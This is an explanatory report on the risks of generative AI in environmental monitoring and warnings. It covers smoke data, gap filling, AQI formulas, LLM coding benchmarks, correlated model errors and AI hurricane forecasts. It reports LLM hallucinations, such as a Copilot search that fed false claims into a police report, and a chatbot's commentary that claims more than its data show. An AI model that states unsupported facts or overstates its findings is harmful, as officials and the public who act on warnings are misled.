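# Safeguards for generative AI in public safety decisions, including environmental monitoring

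## How monitoring data lead to safety decisions, and where generative AI enters

Generative AI is software that produces new content, such as text, images, code, data values or forecasts, from patterns learned in training. Its best-known form is the large language model (LLM), which works mainly with text and underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Environmental agencies, emergency services, police forces and plant operators use or plan to use generative AI to summarise monitoring data, forecast hazards, suggest sites to inspect, draft warnings and advise plant staff. A mistake in any of these tasks can keep people from hearing of a danger in time, or make them evacuate when there is none. Safeguards are the checks, limits and fallback arrangements that stop such mistakes before they do harm. The right safeguard depends on the stage at which the AI is used and how much the safety decision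 relies on its output.

### One smoke episode, from sensor to record

In July 2026, smoke spread over Wisconsin. *What to know when it comes to smoke forecasting* (Thoresen, 2026), a report for the radio station WXPR, described the episode as one of the worst, in both severity and extent, since the state's records began in the 2000s.

Agencies follow such an episode by measuring PM2.5, the fine particles in smoke that people breathe in. The Fire and Smoke Map from AirNow, a US government air quality service, combines data from permanent regulatory-grade monitors, temporary monitors that agencies set up during fires, and low-cost sensors, many of them privately owned. The low-cost sensors cover places that have no official monitor. A device that goes offline appears on the map as a grey circle, and AirNow warns users that data may be late, missing or contain errors. Other systems fill gaps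 in the data with estimated values, a practice known as imputation.

Raw pollutant concentrations mean little to most people, so software converts them into a monitoring metric, a number that a fixed rule computes from measurements. For a low-cost sensor, the software first applies a correction equation and then a formula called NowCast (AirNow, 2021). NowCast averages over many hours when air quality is stable and over fewer when it changes fast. The software then converts the result to the US Air Quality Index, where 0 to 50 is good, 101 to 150 (orange) is unhealthy for sensitive groups, 151 to 200 (red) is unhealthy for everyone, and anything above 300 is hazardous.

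A forecaster then has to predict tomorrow's air quality. Alex Oser, a meteorologist at Wisconsin's Department of Natural Resources, told Thoresen (*Quick guide*, 2026) that the department uses monitor readings, the trend of the previous days (especially upwind) and forecasts. According to WTOP News' *Michigan updates air quality alert system as wildfire smoke season approaches* (2026), Michigan's senior air quality meteorologist, Jim Haywood, dislikes forecasting smoke more than 24 to 48 hours ahead, partly because smoke from distant fires may either reach the ground or pass high overhead.

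Next, an official compares the forecast with a threshold, the value at which some action is due. Wisconsin issues an alert once the air reaches orange, and it issued nearly two dozen in the summer of 2025. Michigan used to issue alerts only at red and a milder "advisory" at orange, but in 2026 it began issuing alerts at orange. A threshold is a choice about how much risk to tolerate, so competent agencies can set different thresholds for the same level of smoke.

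Residents learn of the alert from the news, AirNow's website or an email service called EnviroFlash. They stay indoors or switch on an air cleaner, and a building manager may shut the intake for outside air. Finally, the agency files its readings, forecasts and alerts. When regulators judge whether an area complies with national air standards, they count only readings from monitors that meet federal requirements, and exclude those from other sensors even if they led people to stay indoors.

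### Formula, classifier and generative model

NowCast is a fixed formula, so the same readings always give the same number, and anyone can redo the arithmetic. A conventional classifier is less transparent because it learns its rule from examples, but it can only choose from a set list of labels. *Using AI to Assess and Manage Environmental Risk* (Orenstein, 2025), a guide for public agencies, describes one that Bangladesh's Department of the Environment uses to find illegal brick kilns in satellite images. Such a classifier can miss a kiln or mark one that is not there, and testers can count both errors by comparing its output with a list of known kilns.

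An LLM builds its answer fragment by fragment rather than choosing from a set list. It computes a probability for each possible next fragment, and the software then picks one, usually with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. Operators can reduce the randomness, which makes the answers more consistent but not more accurate. Some answers will be hallucinations, plausible statements that are false, and Orenstein notes that no method removes these completely. Hallucinations look like any other answer to a duty officer, because an LLM can produce a well-formed sentence even without the relevant information, whereas a dead sensor leaves a grey circle on the map.

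Generative models can be used at almost any step in the smoke chain. They can estimate the missing hours, write the code that computes the metric, produce the forecast, brief the official, draft the alert and write up the log. They can also introduce errors. For example, analysts draw the smoke plumes on AirNow's map from satellite images, and satellites detect smoke at any height, including smoke that never reaches the air people breathe. An LLM summarising the map for a county office could easily report a high-altitude plume as "smoke is affecting the county", and readers could not tell from the wording that this was wrong.

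### Four roles

The same model can be nearly harmless or dangerous depending on what its output is allowed to do.

| Role | Example in a smoke episode | What stands between an error and the public |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | A chatbot summarises earlier smoke events for a forecaster | The forecaster's other sources, if the forecaster consults them |
| Drafts | An LLM writes an alert that an officer edits and signs | The officer's reading of the draft |
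| Recommends | A model proposes an alert for three counties | The official's readiness to overrule it |
| Acts | An AI agent sends the alert or shuts a building's air intake | Limits and fail-safes that engineers built in beforehand |

An AI agent is software in which a model chooses and carries out actions, such as querying a database or sending a message. Automatic action is older than LLMs. For example, the flood forecasting system that Google built with India's Central Water Commission, which Orenstein also describes, uses machine learning and automatically sends alerts to smartphones in the affected area. When a model only recommends an action, human review is a weaker check than it looks, because people tend to follow automated suggestions and overlook evidence against them (automation bias).

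A British case from 2025 suggests that informing, which seems the mildest of the four, can have serious consequences. On 16 October, a safety advisory group in Birmingham, which advises the city council on public events, decided to keep supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv out of a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. After public criticism, West Midlands Police gave the group a written report for a new meeting on 24 October, which the group's chair described as a wholly fresh consideration. The report cited a match against West Ham United in November 2023 as Maccabi's most recent in Britain, but that match never took place. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026) traced the error to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, based on what an interviewee from the force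 said.

The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by British MPs, found that some of the police's key claims about disorder at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. The police included some of that material in a letter to the advisory group on 10 October, six days before the decision. Part of the police's later report bypassed the force's own intelligence unit, and the group did not press the police on evidence that was partly a matter of public record.

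Cooke found the oral briefings behind the 16 October decision largely accurate and blamed confirmation bias within the force for the strength of its case, so the ban can't be attributed to Copilot alone. But he also thought the false claims would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban, and the match went ahead without the visiting supporters. At each stage, somebody took the previous person's word. When nobody traces a claim to its source, a tool that only provides information can determine the outcome of a decision that depends on that claim.

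### Missed alarms and false alarms

Errors in this chain harm people through either missed alarms, where no warning or action follows a real hazard, or false alarms, where there is a warning or action for a hazard that does not occur.

When a smoke warning is missed, people with asthma exercise outdoors and schools hold sports days in bad air. The harm from one such day is hard to measure, but the total harm from smoke is large. A study that Thoresen cites links chronic smoke exposure to an average of 24,100 deaths a year in the 48 contiguous US states, though most of that exposure presumably has nothing to do with missed warnings. A flash flood or gas leak, by contrast, injures people within minutes.

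False alarms lead families to evacuate and businesses to close unnecessarily, and people who have evacuated twice for no reason may not do so a third time. False alarms can also cause direct physical harm. AirNow advises people without air conditioning not to close their windows when heat and smoke coincide, but a false smoke warning on a hot day could lead some households to close them and overheat.

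Agencies normally balance missed episodes against false alarms by adjusting the warning threshold. A lower threshold catches more real episodes but produces more false alarms. A free-text summary from an LLM has no threshold to adjust, and it may favor one error over the other without anyone having chosen that. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The questions were not hazard forecasts, but a similar bias in a warning office would cause more false alarms.

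### One model in many places

A forecaster who misreads a bulletin may affect only one district, but if thirty districts use the same model to interpret it, all thirty may get the same misreading. If they do, comparing interpretations with neighbouring districts won't reveal the error. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits the formal account to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off, because the failures coincide.

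If N forecasters make errors with an average correlation of ρ, together they are equivalent to about N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model. Ten copies were therefore equivalent to roughly 1.4 independent forecasters, and a simulated market of ten did no better than one copy alone.

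Using a different model helps, but different models still often make the same errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Across four data sets, errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.73 to 0.91, and errors from two different models correlated at 0.37 to 0.60. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, about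 5%, so no vote among them could have produced the right answers to those problems.

Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that any claim of "too much" agreement needs a baseline for independence, because some questions are hard for everyone. Human forecasters offer one rough baseline. Spiro puts the usual correlation between their errors at 0.1 to 0.3, compared with 0.77 for the three models Spiro studied. Spiro found no sign that the models' errors had spread to expert human forecasters, though the test was too weak to detect a small effect.

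None of these experiments used hazard data, so the exact figures will not apply to a warning office. Even there, though, a second chatbot is probably a poor check on the first, and a monitor reading or a telephone call to the next county is probably a better one. A shared formula such as NowCast would also repeat any flaw everywhere it is used, but engineers can inspect it and correct it once for all users.

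### How far use has gone

Official use is growing from a modest base. In *Artificial Intelligence & State Environmental Protection Agencies*, written for the association of US state environmental agencies, Rakouskas and Grumbles (2026) describe a cautious approach. Many agencies begin with emails, translations and summaries of technical documents, and some use machine learning to identify facilities at risk of a violation. Better smoke forecasts are still mostly a prospect. They want agency staff to make the final decision in every case. *EPA use of artificial intelligence skyrockets* (Borst, 2025) reports that the federal Environmental Protection Agency's internal list of AI uses grew from 17 in December 2024 to 103 by July 2025, although the list includes systems that existed only as ideas. Agencies can adopt AI faster in emergencies. Orenstein reports that after the Myanmar earthquake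 of March 2025, a Chinese government agency built a translation system for rescue teams on the DeepSeek platform in seven hours.

Unofficial use is much harder to measure because it isn't on any such list. The Copilot search in Birmingham was unauthorised, and the chief constable twice told MPs that AI had played no part before he wrote to correct himself. An emergency manager who pastes a bulletin into a personal chatbot account may leave even less evidence.

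## From sensor readings to a reported number

Before a monitor's readings appear as a colour on a public map, software handles the hours the monitor missed, and a formula converts the readings into an index value. Generative AI can be used in both steps. Forecasters and officials seldom go back to the raw readings, so a mistake in either step can reach the alert unnoticed.

### How a generative model fills a gap

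A network of citizen-science sensors in Fresno, California, has gaps in its data because the power or the network connection sometimes fails, according to *Graph-Based Physics-Guided Urban PM2.5 Air Quality Imputation with Constrained Monitoring Data* (2025). The simplest ways to fill a gap are to insert the long-run average or to draw a straight line from the last reading before the gap to the first one after it (linear interpolation). A straight line suits quantities that change slowly, but it can't show a smoke plume that arrived and left during the gap.

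A generative model instead produces readings that resemble the records on which engineers trained it. Diffusion models, better known for generating images, do this by learning to remove noise. During training, engineers take a stretch of real readings, hide some of them and bury the hidden ones in random noise, in many small steps. If X is the true value, the noisy value after k steps is

Z(k) = √a(k) × X + √(1 − a(k)) × ε

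where ε is random noise and a(k) falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as k grows. After one step the value is almost intact, and after the last step almost nothing but noise remains. A neural network receives the noisy values, the readings that stayed visible and a grid that marks which is which, and it learns to predict ε.

To fill a real gap, the software starts with random noise in the empty cells, and the network removes a little of it at each step until plausible readings remain. Different starting noise produces different readings, so the software repeats the process, say 20 times, takes the median as its estimate and treats the spread of the 20 results as a measure of uncertainty.

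A neural network that fills gaps in a sensor's record can use readings from neighbouring hours, other pollutants at the same site and, in some designs, other stations. *Filling the Missings* (2025) tested one such method on hourly PM2.5 readings and on road traffic data. The method first interpolates across the gap, then gives the network the interpolated record and a table of which sensors are neighbours. If the readings on both sides of a gap are 20 µg/m³ (micrograms per cubic metre), the interpolated line is flat at 20, and any evidence of a plume during the gap has to come from other data.

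### Testing on readings that researchers hide

Nobody knows the true value of a lost reading, so researchers test these models by hiding readings they do have and comparing the models' estimates with the originals. Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *GAUDI*, did this with an Italian record of 13 variables, including carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides, benzene, temperature and humidity, but not PM2.5. They trained on the earliest 60% of the record and tested on the last 20%. They hid half of the 21,292 measured values in the test part, mostly in blocks of four time steps by three variables, because real outages tend to remove several neighbouring values at once.

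The table gives the root mean square error (RMSE) of four methods, a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight. Errors are in standard deviations of each variable, so an error of 1 is as large as the variable's ordinary variation. CSDI is a diffusion model from 2021, and GAUDI is the new design.

| Method | RMSE | Share of true values inside the "90%" range |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 1.53 | – |
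| Linear interpolation | 0.77 | – |
| CSDI | 0.41 | 63% |
| GAUDI | 0.45 | 53% |

Both diffusion models roughly halved the error of linear interpolation, so an agency that has to fill a gap has good reason to consider one. But for absolute humidity, which changes slowly, linear interpolation had a lower error (0.11) than CSDI (0.16) or GAUDI (0.27).

The uncertainty ranges were much worse than the estimates. A 90% range should miss the true value one time in ten, but these missed it about four times in ten. An officer who sees "25, probably between 15 and 35" would trust the filled value far more than they should. Li and colleagues did not test a way to correct the ranges and concluded that reliable ones would need further work.

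The results also depend heavily on the test. The paper's abstract reports an earlier experiment in which GAUDI slightly outperformed a local version of CSDI, 0.340 against 0.355, and the paper acknowledges that this comparison was selected afterwards from archived runs. In the fuller test, which used CSDI's official code, CSDI did better. An agency that chose its software from the abstract would have picked GAUDI, despite its worse result in the fuller test.

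The models could also use readings from both before and after each gap. During an ongoing outage, a live map has only the earlier readings, so its errors are probably larger.

### Why a good average can hide a bad peak

Li and colleagues did not score pollution peaks separately, and it is hard to judge accuracy at the peaks from an overall error. Suppose researchers hide 100 hourly readings and a model fills them in. It is off by 2 µg/m³ in each of 96 ordinary hours, but in four smoky hours it estimates 25 µg/m³ when the true value was 150. The average error is only 6.9 µg/m³, even though the model missed the only four hours that called for a warning. The RMSE is 25 µg/m³, high enough to suggest a problem, but many moderate errors could produce the same figure.

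Diffusion models can miss peaks because most of the hours in their training data are ordinary, so most of the plausible ways to complete a quiet record are quiet too. Even if three of the 20 generated versions contain a plume, the median will not show it. The plume will appear only in the uncertainty range, which is the part of the output that performed worst in the Italian test.

Real outages may also coincide with the hazard. A wildfire can burn through a power line, and a flood can wash away the gauge that measures it. Hiding values at random doesn't reproduce that link. The Fresno study used 41 of its 51 sensors, keeping those whose gaps lasted no more than an hour. That is a sensible way to get clean data, but it leaves out the long outages that would worry an emergency manager most.

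A safety test would hide data from the worst hours, in blocks as long as real outages, and report the error for those hours separately. It would also count how often the filled record falls on the wrong side of the threshold for action, because that is the error that affects the public.

### One day with four lost hours

Take a day on which a monitor records 20 µg/m³ of PM2.5 in each of 20 hours and loses the other four, during which smoke at 150 passes over. The true daily mean is

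(20 × 20 + 4 × 150) / 24 = 41.7 µg/m³

which is above the US 24-hour standard of 35. If a model fills the gap with 25, the mean drops to 20.8, and the day looks clean. If the agency simply leaves the four hours out, the mean is 20.0.

Leaving out the four missing hours gives the least accurate number, but it is still safer than filling them in, because the record shows that they are missing. A reviewer can then calculate that the 24-hour mean exceeds 35 µg/m³ only if those hours average more than 110 µg/m³. Readings from the next monitor upwind will often show whether that is likely. A filled record has a value for all 24 hours, so nobody has a reason to check.

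Completeness rules would not necessarily prevent the error. For ozone, AirNow-Tech's *AQI Calculations Overview*, a guide for agencies that report to AirNow, requires data for six of the eight hours (75%) in each eight-hour average, and 13 of the day's 17 averages. If an agency applied the same 75% rule to the day of particle readings above, it would accept the day, because 20 of 24 hours is 83%.

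Gap filling is still useful. A researcher who wants a ten-year trend loses little if a few peaks are too low, and many forecasting models can't run on a record with missing values. The danger comes when someone later uses a value produced for those purposes as evidence that the air was safe at a given hour.

### The index formula and its table

The Air Quality Index (AQI) converts a concentration into a number by drawing straight lines between fixed points called breakpoints. The rule is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix G to Part 58*:

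I = (I_high − I_low) / (B_high − B_low) × (C − B_low) + I_low

C is the concentration, B_low and B_high are the breakpoints on either side of it, and I_low and I_high are the index values for those breakpoints. For PM2.5, the software truncates C to one decimal place before the calculation, then rounds the resulting index value, I, to a whole number. It calculates I for each pollutant and reports the highest value.

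The arithmetic is easy, but the table of breakpoints changes. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced the present one on 6 May 2024. EPA's *Final Updates to the Air Quality Index (AQI) for Particulate Matter* (2024), a fact sheet, sets the old and new values side by side, in µg/m³ averaged over 24 hours:

| Category | Index | Before May 2024 | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0–50 | 0.0–12.0 | 0.0–9.0 |
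| Moderate | 51–100 | 12.1–35.4 | 9.1–35.4 |
| Unhealthy for sensitive groups | 101–150 | 35.5–55.4 | 35.5–55.4 |
| Unhealthy | 151–200 | 55.5–150.4 | 55.5–125.4 |
| Very unhealthy | 201–300 | 150.5–250.4 | 125.5–225.4 |
| Hazardous | 301 and above | 250.5 and above | 225.5 and above |

A daily mean of 130 µg/m³ shows what an outdated table does. On the old table the result is

(200 − 151) / (150.4 − 55.5) × (130 − 55.5) + 151 = 189 (Unhealthy)

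and on the present one it is

(300 − 201) / (225.4 − 125.5) × (130 − 125.5) + 201 = 205 (Very unhealthy).

Both results look reasonable, so the wrong one is hard to spot by eye. A test will also miss the error if it only uses readings between 35.5 and 55.4. That band did not change, because EPA kept its 24-hour standard, so a reading of 40 gives 112 with both tables.

Old breakpoint tables are easy to find. AirNow-Tech's *The AQI Equation (2015)* is still online, though it is clearly labeled as obsolete since May 2024. In *Updated USEPA NAAQS for PM2.5*, a thread on PurpleAir's forum, the sensor maker told a customer that it planned to update the breakpoints in its sensors, but not soon. An LLM's training text includes twelve years of material using the 2012 table, so the LLM may well use that table unless its software makes it look up the current one.

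Looking up the official text helps, but official texts contain mistakes. The worked example in the federal regulation still uses old ozone breakpoints, so it gives an index of 206 for an eight-hour ozone level of 0.130 parts per million, whereas the table just above it gives 226. An LLM that copied the example instead of the table would be wrong while citing the right document. In December 2024, EPA corrected a monitoring equation that had a minus sign instead of a plus (Federal Register, 2024). Sher Ali, a chemist in Pakistan, pointed out in a letter, *Correction in of Technical Assistance Document (EPA-454/B-24-002)* (2026), that a worked example in EPA's guide to the index has 0.78 where it should have 0.078. Calculating that line as printed gives an index above 2,500, on a scale that runs to 500. A simple range check would catch that error but would miss the incorrect 206, which falls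 within the scale.

The table may change again. EPA asked a federal appeals court to strike down the 2024 soot standard, which was issued in the same rule as the table's new breakpoints. In *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*, Daly (2026) reported in June that the court had refused and left the standard in force for now.

### Wrong units and wrong hours

The formula accepts any number, including one in the wrong unit. Some instruments report particles in milligrams per cubic metre rather than micrograms. A reading of 0.13 milligrams equals 130 micrograms, but if the software treats it as 0.13 micrograms, the index is 1 and the category is Good. An error that makes the air look clean is more dangerous than the opposite one, which somebody will probably notice because the reading is a thousand times too high.

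Confusing averaging periods causes subtler errors. An ozone level of 0.130 ppm scores 226 as an eight-hour average but 107 as a one-hour average, because the regulation has a separate column for each. An LLM given a spreadsheet with the entry "ozone: 0.130" cannot determine which column applies unless the file states the period.

The same readings can give different daily means depending on when the day starts. AirNow-Tech computes the daily PM2.5 index from midnight to midnight in local standard time. If the four smoky hours of the earlier example run from 10 p.m. to 2 a.m., two of them fall on each date, and both days have a mean of 30.8 µg/m³, below the standard. A script that uses Universal Time, as many data feeds do, starts the day at 6 p.m. in Wisconsin. It puts all four hours into one day and gets a mean of 41.7 µg/m³, above the standard.

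### NowCast and the live map

A 24-hour mean is too slow for someone who wants to know whether to go running now. For that purpose the AirNow map uses NowCast, which weights the last 12 hourly readings, c1 (the latest) to c12, as follows:

w = lowest reading / highest reading, but at least 0.5

NowCast = (c1 + w·c2 + w²·c3 + … + w¹¹·c12) / (1 + w + w² + … + w¹¹)

When pollution levels are steady, w is close to 1 and the result is close to a plain 12-hour average. When they change quickly, w is 0.5 and the latest hour carries half the weight. The software then applies the AQI formula to the result as if it were a 24-hour mean.

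Gap filling is therefore riskier on the live map than in the daily record. Suppose the four lost hours at 150 µg/m³ are the most recent four. With the true readings, NowCast is 142 and the index is 217 (Very unhealthy). With the gap filled at 25, NowCast is 23 and the index is 77 (Moderate). If the gap is left open, there is no result, because EPA's method requires readings for at least two of the latest three hours. A duty officer would then see a blank on the map and know to look elsewhere, whereas the filled value shows a reassuring yellow during the worst hours of the episode.

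### LLMs that write the calculation

An LLM can also make mistakes with numbers it has been given. One way to reduce this risk is to withhold the numbers from it. *VayuChat* (Acharya, Pisharodi and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot for Indian air quality data in which the LLM receives the user's question and a description of the data tables, but not the tables themselves. The LLM writes a short Python program, which runs on the real data in a closed environment, and the user receives the result along with the code. The data include daily readings from India's Central Pollution Control Board from 2017 to 2024, population figures, and the funding that cities received to clean up their air.

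This design removes one kind of hallucination, since the LLM no longer has to recall or copy readings, but the program may still fail to answer the question. *VayuBench and VayuChat* (Acharya, Pisharodi and colleagues, 2025) measures how often programs succeed, using 5,000 questions with verified answers. The researchers wrote 65 questions after talking to air quality experts and policy staff, then turned them into templates that yielded about 26,000 variants. They sampled 5,000 of these and had another LLM reword them, with a human check of the wording. They gave the questions to 13 open models and collected five answers per question from each.

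The best model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, wrote code that ran 99% of the time and was correct 79% of the time. So about one program in five ran without an error but produced a wrong result. One program added up pollution by city when the question was about states. Another returned the number 31.3582 when the question asked for the name of a state. A user would notice the second mistake, but would need to read the code to discover that the first program had grouped the data by city.

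The overall score hides weaker results on the questions closest to safety work. These questions ask about rule-based patterns, such as the number of days on which Mumbai exceeded the World Health Organization's limit. They make up only 2.5% of the test, and the best model got 56% of them right. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, produced code that ran for 81% of them but a correct answer for only 6%. Nearly half of the test's questions ask for a simple comparison of places, such as which station had the highest average in a given month, and the best model got 98% of those right. If the seven categories had counted equally, the best model's overall score would have been about 70%.

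No model tested on the 45 questions in *VayuBuddy* (2024), the team's earlier system, could count the days on which Mumbai exceeded the World Health Organization's guideline for PM2.5. This may be partly because the data don't include the limit, so a model has to supply it from memory. It can again pick an outdated one, since the organization lowered its 24-hour guideline from 25 to 15 µg/m³ in 2021.

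A second attempt hardly helps. The chance that at least one of two answers was right was 81%, compared with 79% for a single answer. When the best model misread a question, it usually misread it the same way again. Sustainability Lab's *Benchmark Results* nevertheless recommends multiple attempts and a check for wrong column names. Wrong column names were the most common cause of crashes, but they affected only about 1% of the best model's answers. Neither measure would catch many of the other wrong answers, which made up 20% of the total. Without an answer key, a user with two different results can't tell which is correct.

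These figures come from 2025 and from models that are small by today's standards. Acharya and colleagues left out commercial models because of the cost, and current ones would probably do much better. The test was also easier than an agency's daily work in some respects. The tables were clean, the units were consistent, each question had a single answer, and the set-up described every column. The models did not have to compute a NowCast value, cope with an outage or notice that a sensor was broken.

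A case study in the *VayuChat* paper points to a further problem that better code won't solve. The computed numbers may be right, but the commentary claims more than they support. The team used the chatbot to examine Delhi's severe pollution in December 2024, and found that PM2.5 peaked at 345 µg/m³ on 18 December. The commentary claims that a small drop in wind speed worsened the air "within hours", but the pollution data are daily, so they can't show changes over hours. It also describes three pollutants as strongly correlated, although the highest correlation in the table is 0.47, which means that one pollutant accounts for about 22% of the variation in the other.

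### An LLM that chooses the limit

VayuChat uses an LLM to calculate. EnQyMo, an indoor air monitoring system from the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, also uses LLMs to decide which readings are too high. *Large Language Model based air quality monitoring and localized alert generation* (Vieira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) presents it as an alternative to fixed limits. A device in each room measures carbon dioxide, particles and other pollutants. At regular intervals, an LLM agent compares recent readings, such as those from the last two minutes, with technical standards that the software retrieves from a document store. If a reading is too high, another agent searches medical literature for related diseases, and the system uses Bluetooth beacons to locate the phones of people in that room and send them an alert.

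An LLM is appealing because standards are long, differ between countries and change, and few office managers will read them. It could also extend the system to noise or vibration without a programmer writing new rules.

The published tests show that the system can deliver alerts to phones. In a laboratory, the team simulated a pollution event, and three phones in the room received the alert. In a separate simulation with up to 100 virtual phones, delivery and confirmation took 51 milliseconds on average at the highest load. That figure excludes the LLMs' processing time because the team sent a made-up alert straight into the delivery system.

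The LLMs' ability to find the right limits remains untested. The team reports no comparison with limits that an expert took from the same standards, and no count of missed or false alarms. Its description of the laboratory test refers to "configured safety thresholds", which suggests that a person may have set the limits in advance. The two-minute window is also risky because exposure limits usually apply to an average over 15 minutes, eight hours or a day. An agent that compares a two-minute burst from a toaster with a 24-hour limit will raise a false alarm. The sample alert in the paper states a risk level and possible diseases, but not the measured concentration or the limit, so the recipient cannot check it.

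An LLM could do the useful part of this job with much less risk by reading the standard once instead of reinterpreting it every two minutes. It could propose a limit and quote the passage that contains the number, the unit and the averaging period. A specialist in occupational health would compare the proposal with the passage and approve it, and ordinary software would then apply the stored limit. When the standard changes, the LLM could flag the change and propose a new limit, so people would review only a few numbers a year.

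### Safeguards and the errors that get past them

Engineers should also write the index calculation once, test it and give each revision a version number, and the LLM should only call it. A well-designed function requires the pollutant, concentration, unit, averaging period and date, and does not run if any of them is missing. It returns the index, the category and the version of the table used. Good test values for the PM2.5 table are concentrations whose index changed in 2024, such as 10 µg/m³, which used to give 42 (Good) and should now give 53 (Moderate). Storing the table version with each result also prevents false trends. A day at 130 µg/m³ was recorded as 189 in 2023, but the same concentration now scores 205 because the table changed.

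Such a function will repeat any mistake that its programmers copied from an official document. It also can't detect when the LLM has passed it the wrong station or day, the kind of mistake that the Indian test exposed. And an LLM can still misstate a correct result. Software can prevent the simplest misstatements by inserting the number and category into the text, so that the LLM never retypes them. But a reader who knows the data still needs to check claims about causes and trends, like those in the Delhi study.

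Keeping the raw readings lets people undo a bad correction. The Fresno network, for instance, adjusts the readings from its low-cost sensors with a formula fitted to the nearest official station. If that formula proves wrong, the network can recalculate from the raw readings, provided nobody has overwritten them. Raw readings don't help when the sensor was faulty or had lost accuracy with age, and they can't restore an hour that no instrument measured. They also don't help during an emergency unless somebody looks at them.

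A filled value needs a flag recording that it is an estimate, which model produced it and how wide its range is. The flag has to carry over to every number calculated from that value, so that a daily mean has a note such as "20 of 24 hours measured". Flags are easily lost when someone exports a table without the extra column, or when an LLM summarises the day as "PM2.5 averaged 21" and drops the note. A flag also doesn't show whether the estimate is accurate, and the Italian results suggest that the attached range can be badly misleading. For live decisions, agencies would therefore do better with a stricter rule that lets an estimate prompt an investigation but not serve as evidence that the air is safe. This rule would leave more blanks on the map and require more calls to neighbouring counties.

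Comparing a result with a second sensor or calculation catches mistakes that are not visible in the result itself, but only to the extent that the two are independent. A power cut can disable every sensor in a valley at once. Two low-cost sensors calibrated against the same official station will share that station's errors, and two programs that use the same outdated table will produce the same wrong number. Two monitors can also disagree when both are right, because smoke often fills one valley and misses the next. An officer who discards the odd reading as a fault could miss the first sign of a fire.

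## Forecasts and the decision to warn

Sensor readings describe the present, but an official who may have to order an evacuation needs to know what will happen in two or three days. No forecast of this is certain, because measurements of the atmosphere are incomplete and small errors in them lead to larger errors in the forecast over time. A useful forecast therefore gives a probability, and the official has to decide whether it is high enough to act on. Generative models now produce some of the best probability forecasts for hurricanes and heatwaves.

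### How a model draws many futures

A physics-based weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and uses a supercomputer to solve the equations that govern it. To get probabilities, a forecasting centre runs the model many times from slightly different starting points. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is a member.

A generative model learns from past weather instead. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Google DeepMind. The model takes two snapshots of the global atmosphere, six hours apart, and produces the next one on a grid with cells about 28 km wide. It then uses its output as the latest snapshot and repeats, so 60 steps make a 15-day forecast. At each step it draws 32 random numbers that slightly alter the network, and different numbers produce a different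 forecast. The same 32 numbers apply across the whole globe, which helps keep the weather in each forecast consistent from place to place.

Training teaches the network how far apart the futures should be. The network makes two forecasts, x1 and x2, of a quantity whose true value is y, and receives the penalty

(|x1 − y| + |x2 − y|) / 2 − |x1 − x2| / 2

If the true temperature was 30 °C, two forecasts of 27 °C receive a penalty of 3, while forecasts of 27 °C and 33 °C receive none. The second term stops the ensemble from collapsing into a single average. Spreading the forecasts too widely also raises the average penalty, because both will often land on the same side of the true temperature and far from it.

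The probability of an event is the share of ensemble members that predict it. If 40 of 50 members predict hurricane-force winds in a town, the forecast probability is 80%. With 50 members, the smallest probability above zero is 2%, so a one-in-a-thousand disaster will usually not appear in any of them. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the company raised its hurricane ensemble from 50 members to 1,000 this year to capture such cases.

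These percentages are only useful if they are calibrated, meaning that events forecast at 30% happen about 30% of the time. A good forecast must also separate dangerous days from safe ones. An office that announced the long-run average every day would be calibrated without doing this.

### Hurricanes in 2025 and 2026

The US National Hurricane Center issues an official forecast of each storm's track and intensity (maximum sustained wind speed) every six hours, up to five days ahead. The center first used AI models in its operations in 2025. Its review of that season, *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), found that DeepMind's model slightly outperformed the official Atlantic track forecasts at 12 to 72 hours ahead.

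The gap has since grown. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the meteorologist Michael Lowry, gives results up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's track errors were up to 30% smaller than the official ones at five days. The average official five-day error in the Atlantic in 2025 was 162 nautical miles (300 km). A 30% reduction would be about 90 km, enough to move the forecast landfall from one city to another.

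DeepMind's model only matched the official forecast on intensity, and an NHC tool called HCCA, which combines several models and corrects their known biases, did better. Hurricane Isaias showed the same pattern in October. Conventional models first had the storm heading towards south-eastern Louisiana, while from the start DeepMind's model had it heading for the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. But according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), NHC's blended forecast was better on the storm's strength.

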